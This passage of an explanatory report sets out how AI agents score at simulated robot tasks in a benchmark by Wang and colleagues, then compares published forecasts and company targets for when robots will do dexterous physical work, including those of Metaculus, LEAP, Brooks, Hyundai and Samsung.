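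Wang and colleagues' exam, which tests the newest models, contains 1,156 simulated tasks for 47 robots. An agent may steer the robot directly, write a program or train a policy. The published results cover 456 hard tasks and leave out those that the researchers judged easy or that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, had solved, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary robot work.

In the standard setting, the agent gets only the robot's sensor readings and usually can't start again, but the simulation pauses while the agent computes. In the real-time setting, the simulation keeps running. In the privileged setting, the agent gets the exact position of everything and can start again any number of times. Wang and colleagues treat this setting as an approximate upper limit.

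| Model | Standard (456 tests) | Real-time (54 tests) | Privileged (391 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 34% | 31% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 25% | 7% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 24% | 9% | 43% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 10% | 7% | 38% |

Four other models solved between 2% and 6% of the standard tests, with one attempt per test. Scores also depend on the software that runs the model. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the standard tests in OpenAI's own coding tool but 22% in Anthropic's.

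### Why agents fail at precise contact

Wang and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra two advantages, separately and then together, on the 391 tasks that have both a standard and a privileged test. In this run, it solved 28% with sensors only, 45% when it was given the exact position of every object, and 53% when it could start again or return to a saved point. With both advantages, it solved 68%.

The standard setting raised failure rates most in work that required precision. Agents that reached an assembly stage failed at it 34% of the time in the privileged setting and 80% in the standard one. For placing an object, the failure rate rose from 23% to 35%. In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 had to mount the front guard on a fan. It held the guard 36 to 39 degrees off the fan's axis, but the fit allows only 5, and when it pushed harder, the whole fan moved.

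GPT-6 Astra failed 91 tests at stages that required precision. It solved 19% of them on a second attempt with no extra help, 21% when given the exact position of everything, and 36% with restarts, so exact positions hardly helped. For tests it failed at stages that needed no precision, exact positions raised the share solved from 14% to 34%.

These results most clearly support the explanation that mistakes in physical work are hard to undo. The same model, with no new training, nearly doubled its success rate once it could undo its mistakes. Two thirds of its successes with restarts came from attempts that began at a saved point, which a robot in a kitchen does not have. But restarts also let the model learn how a particular part behaves when pushed, so they make up for some missing data.

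Real-time control explains part of the gap. Wang and colleagues ran 54 tasks both with and without pauses in the simulation. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 with pauses and 17 without, while Gemini 4 Argon solved 15 with pauses and 5 without. Even with pauses, no agent solved half of these tasks. The evidence that missing data also contributes is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues' agent improved greatly with procedures from expert videos, but the restart results show that GPT-6 Astra could already do many tasks that it failed at first.

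Better models seem to be better at getting the robot to the right place. In stages that required contact, the five weaker agents in the exam failed without making contact 9% to 19% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for the three strongest. Most of the remaining failures happened during or after contact. Zhang and colleagues describe the same split, in which general models judge a scene well but struggle to give exact positions and angles.

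Companies' choices also fit this pattern. Sharrock and colleagues note that Figure directed its Helix robots with a language model much smaller than the best available. Speed was one reason, but they think the choice also suggests that movement, more than reasoning, limited what the robots could do. As chores become more complex, the directing model will matter more. According to Epoch AI, Figure has also connected its robots to OpenAI's models, and Elon Musk has described Grok as the future coordinating layer for Tesla's Optimus.

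### Whether better reasoning improves movement

Google's RT-2 provides some evidence that reasoning carries over to physical work. Understanding AI describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside photos of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although no robot recording had included her. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2 and now runs Physical Intelligence, says this convinced him that knowledge from the internet could connect to robot motion. He also calls the movement "totally unimpressive". In another trial, the arm lurched back and forth for several seconds before it got a strawberry into a bowl. Knowledge from the web helped the robot work out where to move but didn't make its motion smooth.

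Opus 4.7's progress with the robot dog is newer evidence. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic made no concerted effort to make its models better at robotics, and they attribute the progress to general scaling. They expect current versions of Claude could fetch the ball with more time and supporting software.

Training a model to write better programs can also improve what a real arm does. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder. On a real arm, its success rate rose from 24% to 84% at lifting a cube and from 12% to 76% at stacking cubes, in 25 trials each. Programs written by experts reached 92% and 84%. The planning software that moved the arm stayed the same, so the model had learned to use it better. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), a model that runs on a single workstation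 adapts a procedure written for one object to others, without further training.

An agent that can't move a robot well by reasoning may still be able to train a policy that moves it well. In one of the exam's tasks, agents controlled two humanoids, joint by joint, in a simulated football match. When they had a graphics processor and a software library for reinforcement learning, the agents trained a policy in 10 of 12 attempts in the standard setting, and won in three of those 10. Without these tools, they wrote the walking motions by hand and lost or drew all 12 matches. The two versions of the task also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that reasoning can improve movement indirectly, as it does when AI agents improve robot training.

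The exam also contains evidence against a direct link. On the privileged tests, where models had complete information and could retry, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 59% and Gemini 4 Argon 43%. When they had to rely on the robot's sensors and succeed on the first try, they solved 25% and 24%, so Opus 5.5's lead almost disappeared. GPT-6 Astra led in both settings, so the pattern isn't universal.

All of these exam results come from simulation, and contact is the hardest thing to simulate accurately. Wang and colleagues have had two agents use a physical arm to play a buzz-wire game, guiding a loop along a bent wire without touching it. They plan to test agents systematically on real robots through the same interface. Insertion and assembly would be the most informative tasks to repeat on those robots with each new generation of language models, keeping the robot and its software the same so that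 any improvement could come only from the model.

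## When robots are expected to do complex physical work

Published forecasts of when machines will take over skilled manual work range from 2026 to 2136. The dates differ partly because the forecasts cover different events, from a robot building with LEGO as well as a small child can to machines doing every human job.

Many of the dates come from Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its users and shows the median, the date by which they see a 50% chance of the event. One of its questions is *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* Another is whether a general-purpose robot that learns from video will be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030. Its question about the first general AI system, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, includes a robotics test.

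Other dates come from surveys. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at particular tasks. *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task*, by Weller and Gould, summarises the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did very well in past forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers general AI.

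Brooks has published dated predictions on his blog since 1 January 2018 and scores them every year. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he explains why he thinks most other people's dates are too early. Companies and governments set targets, including Hyundai Motor Group (2026), Samsung (2026) and the city of Shanghai (Zhu, 2026, *Shanghai Targets 8,000 Humanoid Robots in Factory Push by 2028*).

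| Exact task or event | Date | When made | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines match a kindergartner at LEGO construction | September 2026 (median) | Late 2024 | Metaculus users |
| AI takes over truck driving | 2027 | 2016 | AI researchers, in Weller and Gould |
| 8,000 humanoids at industrial sites in Shanghai | By 2028 | Autumn 2026 | Shanghai, in Zhu |
| Atlas humanoids put car parts in order for assembly | 2028 | January 2026 | Hyundai Motor Group |
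| Atlas humanoids assemble car components | By 2030 | January 2026 | Hyundai Motor Group |
| Factories make a million robots of all kinds a month | Around 2028 to 2029 | April 2025 | AI Futures Project, in the scenario AI 2027 |
| A general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video costs under $20,000 | 74% chance before 2030 | July 2026 | Metaculus users |
| All manufacturing takes place in "AI-Driven Factories" | By 2030 | March 2026 | Samsung |
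| AI and robots replace all jobs | By 2030 | August 2025 | Elon Musk, agreeing with another user's post |
| Robots can help in any home or factory, as part of a "rapid" scenario | End of 2030; experts expect 23% of the panel to pick this scenario | 2025 | LEAP experts |
| A reliable, general household robot | Mid-2032 (median) | November 2025 | Metaculus users |
| First general AI system, which must also build a model Ferrari | October 2032 (median) | July 2026 | Metaculus users |
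| Humanoids assemble wiring, weld and paint in car plants | Not before about 2034 | 2026 | City News Service |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration not before 2026, expensive product not before 2030, affordable one not before 2035 | January 2018 | Brooks |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Not before 2030, but by 2040 | January 2018 | Brooks |
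| Humanoids in use have better than "pathetic" dexterity | Not before 2036 | March 2025 | Brooks |
| AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 | April to May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI takes over surgery | 2053 | 2016 | AI researchers, in Weller and Gould |
| AI can do all human jobs | 2136 | 2016 | AI researchers, in Weller and Gould |

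### A model Ferrari and three other tests

To count as the first general AI system on Metaculus, a single system must meet four conditions. It must pass for human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it. It must average at least 90% on an exam covering many subjects, and do well on a set of programming problems. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, given suitable hardware and ordinary written instructions.

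In March 2026 the median was September 2032, and in July it was October 2032. The system has to meet all four conditions, so this isn't a forecast for robots. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met by a certain year and the four were independent, the chance of all four being met by then would be 0.7⁴, or 24%. If the same breakthrough would deliver all four, it could be as high as 70%.

Still, a system can't meet all four conditions before it can build the Ferrari, so consistent forecasters must expect a robot to do that by October 2032. They may expect it much earlier and think that the conversation test, or getting one system to do everything, will take longer.

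The robotics test is also easier to pass than it sounds, because one demonstration is enough. A robot that succeeded in only 5% of attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 tries. The criteria set no time limit, and the developer can train the robot on the same kit. The robot would still have to handle many small parts, which is much harder than joining a chair's parts with magnets, as Ma and colleagues' robot did. But one success wouldn't show that the robot would be able to build another kit.

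### General AI without a robotics test

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of general AI covers only non-physical work, so a system could meet it without being able to handle objects. The system must be commercially available, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

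The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The experts' forecasts of a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065 assume that this happens. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). This date is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

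Metaculus users expect general AI 18 years earlier than the institute's experts, even though only the Metaculus definition includes a robotics test. That test can't explain the gap, because an extra requirement would make the forecast later. The forecasts also come from different people, and the institute's definition covers every non-physical occupation and sets a cost limit, while Metaculus requires a few specific tests.

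Someone who accepts the institute's median and thinks AI research will speed up robotics would expect the speed-up around the middle of the century. The AI Futures Project expects it much sooner, largely because it expects the necessary AI sooner.

### How LEAP's first results went wrong

In its first LEAP survey, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, but they are slower than most people and need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance. In the rapid scenario, which the blog Bayesian Investor quotes from a related survey with equivalent questions, robots can help in "an arbitrary home or factory anywhere in the world."

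The institute first reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. These figures were the experts' predictions of what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to reality. They were not probabilities that the scenarios would happen.

For example, an expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid". She would answer 25%, even though she gives the rapid scenario no chance. Another expert might think there is a 25% chance of rapid progress and that everyone would recognise it. Her average forecast of the vote would also be 25%, so readers can't tell the two views apart from the published figures.

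After readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected its report and online summary. The corrected wording is that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

Even with the right wording, these figures are a poor guide to progress in robotics. Each scenario also covers novels, scientific research and software, so panelists could choose "rapid" because of what they expect AI to do on a computer, even if they expect robots to still need help with household tasks. Some critics think the slow scenario is too ambitious for a lower bound, citing the Metaculus median of mid-2032 for a household robot. But that question requires a reliable and general robot, and the slow scenario doesn't. Robots can already do parts of what the slow scenario describes, as Figure's dishwasher demonstration showed.

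### Prices, tasks and jobs

The 74% forecast for a robot under $20,000 is mostly about price. The robot must be on sale, general-purpose and able to learn new tasks from video, but the question's title doesn't specify how well it must do them. 1X's NEO, at $20,000, only just misses the price limit. Metaculus users' reasons for expecting a "yes" include uncertainty about how the question will be judged, and their reasons against include the fact that robots still need teleoperation to learn complex tasks. A robot that learned a few simple tasks badly might therefore be enough for a "yes" without being much use to a household.

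Surveys of AI researchers provide the clearest evidence that forecasts depend on how the question is worded. In 2016 Grace's team asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation. The median answers were 45 years and about 120 years, or roughly 2061 and 2136. Weller and Gould give 2051 for tasks, which appears to be a mistake.

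An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The forecast dates for tasks and occupations should therefore be close, but they are 75 years apart. When Grace's team repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the dates had moved to 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. That 69-year gap is still longer than the gap between most of the rival forecasts in the table. People may consider tasks one at a time and find each one feasible, but picture a surgeon's or plumber's whole job when they think of an occupation.

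### What company targets commit to

Hyundai's plan is the most specific of the industrial targets. It starts with parts sequencing, or putting components in the order the assembly line needs them. This involves picking and placing, which robots already do well in warehouses. Assembly comes later. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Hyundai’s Georgia plant won’t just build cars. It’ll assemble robot workers* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics leaders said the robots weren't dexterous enough to threaten many human jobs.

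Sources differ on when Hyundai's Atlas robots are expected to start assembling components. Hyundai's own page says Atlas will expand to component assembly "by 2030", which makes 2030 the latest date, while The Korea Herald's *Hyundai Motor shifts robotics from lab to factory floor with Atlas* (2026) says the wider role will start "from 2030", which makes it the earliest. According to Business Standard's *Hyundai plans to deploy humanoid robots at American factory from 2028* (2026), the robots will take on more work only as Hyundai confirms the benefits for safety and quality, so the expansion could be delayed.

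Reports also differ about production. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution writes that Hyundai plans to make 30,000 robots a year starting in 2028, but Business Standard gives that number as a factory's capacity. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company also plans to use about 25,000 Atlas robots at its own Hyundai and Kia plants "over the next few years". Making them would take about ten months at full capacity, so the pace of deployment will probably depend on how much work the robots can do.

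Samsung's 2030 target has been reported as covering more than the company announced. Samsung said it would turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, using digital copies of its plants and AI agents for logistics, production and quality control. IANS's *Samsung Electronics to shift to AI-driven autonomous factories by 2030* (2026) adds that the company will introduce humanoids "in phases", but gives no date for them. By December, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026), was describing a global network of fully or almost fully automated plants by 2030, with humanoids doing the assembly work.

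Samsung had not yet shown a humanoid of its own. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Late to the race* (2026), both Samsung and LG were expected to present their first two-legged robots in January 2027. Kris Hauser, who leads Samsung's robotics laboratory, has said the company will first automate more than 100 of its factories and then use that experience to develop robots for housework and care. Yang Seung-yoon, an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities, expects serious testing on production lines to begin in 2027. That would leave about three years between the first tests and assembly work across a global company.

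Shanghai's target of 8,000 counts robots regardless of what they do, so a humanoid that carries boxes counts as much as one that fits cables. Shanghai could meet the target even if City News Service is right that humanoids won't be assembling car wiring for at least eight years. The writer of that forecast, who works for the analysis firm CLS Marketwatch, gives no source for it, but it is at least plausible, because a car's wiring is made of the flexible cables that are hardest for robots to handle.

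### Forecasts that have come due

Musk has been too optimistic about Tesla's robot. In July 2024 he wrote on X that Tesla would have useful humanoids in low production for its own use in 2025 and, he hoped, in high production for other companies in 2026. The date for Tesla's own use was wrong, since he said in January 2026 that the company was still making no significant use of Optimus in its factories. He has also endorsed 2030 as the date for replacing all jobs, a much larger claim that leaves Tesla less than five years from January 2026.

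Brooks's record is better, but it helps that most of his predictions are "no earlier than" a given year, so they are wrong only if the event happens sooner. In 2018 he predicted that no robot would provide physical help to elderly people across several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. In summer 2026 he scored this as correct 18 months early, because he had seen no solid demonstration of even one of these tasks. He did the same for his prediction about robots that carry a parcel from a van into a house.

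He admits that both will take much longer than he thought in 2018. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" counts as correct whether the robot arrives in 2029 or 2079, so the score shows that he was right to doubt the optimists but not that he can predict when the robot will arrive. His predictions that something will happen by a certain date are a harder test. He predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would happen more than once a week by 2026, and they won't. He also says that his predictions overall have been slightly too optimistic, which is a reason to be cautious about his hope of dexterous hands by 2040.

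Brooks also judges his predictions by his own standards. He doesn't accept driverless taxis as fully driverless because people can intervene remotely. That standard is reasonable, and important for robots that may have a hidden operator, but a neutral judge might score some cases differently. In summer 2026 he wrote that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any American home, and that the "homes" in humanoid videos were film sets. Physical Intelligence had already tested a wheeled robot in three real homes, and in September Figure tested its humanoid in 30. Neither test shows a robot coping with the steps, clutter and narrow gaps that his prediction requires, so he can still claim to be right, but his complaint about film sets no longer applies to all the evidence.

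The researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted too late a date for essay writing and too early a date for folding laundry, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. They expected AI to write better high-school essays than people in 2026, but language models could write good ones by about 2023. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker by about 2022. Four years later, robots fold simple items well, but no robot handles the full range of clothes for customers, and Dyna claims only 60% of human speed at folding napkins. Their predicted date for truck driving, 2027, is near.

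The LEGO date, 18 September 2026, has also passed, but it was a median. Forecasters saw an even chance that the event would come later, so a single late event doesn't show that they were wrong. In late 2024, Metaculus users still gave a 25% chance to dates before 15 June 2024. Either some of them hadn't updated their forecasts, or they thought that a machine might already have reached parity without anyone settling the question.

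Probabilities are easier to score. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If a robot that meets the criteria goes on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030, the 74% forecast will score (0.74 − 1)², or 0.07. If not, it will score 0.74², or 0.55. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster can't get a good score just by being cautious, as is possible with "no earlier than".

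Few company targets have come due. One was for the Atlas training centre at Hyundai's Georgia plant, which the company had promised for 2026. The centre began pilot operations in June and was in full operation by September, according to Lee. Opening it on time is weak evidence of when the robots will be able to assemble cars. Chea (2025), in *Hyundai's Georgia plant to use Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robot from October*, reported that a field trial would start at the plant in October 2025, with a market launch in 2028. Parts sequencing was to be the first task, as it still is in the plan for 2028.

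### First demonstration, reliable product and wide use

Sorting the forecasts by the kind of event they date removes a good deal of the disagreement:

| Event | Earliest date | Latest date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 2026 (LEGO) | 2032 (model Ferrari) | 6 years |
| Reliable product or routine factory use | 2028 (Atlas putting parts in order) | 2040 (Brooks's outer date for dexterous hands) | 12 years |
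| Wide use | Around 2028 to 2029 (a million robots a month in AI 2027) | 2136 (all human jobs) | More than 100 years |

The first two gaps are small enough that differences in the tasks could explain much of the remaining disagreement. Hyundai could have Atlas assembling components in 2030, and Brooks could still be right that humanoids' dexterity will be pathetic in 2036. The robot might press large parts into place in a fixture, on a line that engineers had arranged for it. A laboratory's robot could also build the model Ferrari in 2032, after many failed attempts, using hands that no factory would buy.

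Turning a demonstration into a product takes time because customers need the robot to work nearly every time. According to Vedomosti, Agility's Digit is about 98% accurate in warehouses, and Apptronik's Apollo 2 achieved 96% in tests at Mercedes-Benz plants. Vedomosti also cites an October 2026 study by a Fraunhofer institute for production technology in Germany, which found that work involving complex manipulation or improvisation still needs human supervision. This is consistent with few robots being reliable products, even though robots have demonstrated some assembly skills.

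Sorting the forecasts resolves much less of the disagreement about wide use. The 2136 date is an outlier, probably in large part because of how the question was worded, but a large gap remains without it. Brooks thinks that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread after it becomes a solid product, and that hardware takes longer. At that pace, if dexterous hands arrive between 2030 and 2040, wide use would come after 2050. He argues that reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale use. In AI 2027, by contrast, mass production follows within a year or two of superintelligence.

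Brooks's main example is the self-driving car. He first saw a talk about one driving on a German motorway in 1987, and rode in a predecessor of Waymo's taxis in 2012. In 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Part of the delay was the time needed to make the technology safe enough for public roads, so the example doesn't show how fast a finished robot would spread.

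Denain and Rivière avoid this problem by counting only the time needed to make the robots. Their estimate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, three years after a surge in demand, falls between the two positions. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a professional forecaster made a similar point, writing that making 7 million jobs disappear would take "a lot of robots". If each robot replaced one worker, making that many would take the world between two and five years at Denain and Rivière's rate. If robots worked longer hours than people, fewer would be needed and making them would take less time.

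Brooks cites SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as an example of fast growth in complex hardware. Its total number of launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which surprised him. If humanoid shipments grew at that rate from their 2026 level of about 50,000 a year, they would reach 10 million a year in late 2042. If they kept doubling every five months, as they do now, they would get there in 2029. The 13-year gap depends on whether making robots will be like making rockets, or whether AI can speed up industry in a way not seen in any of Brooks's examples.
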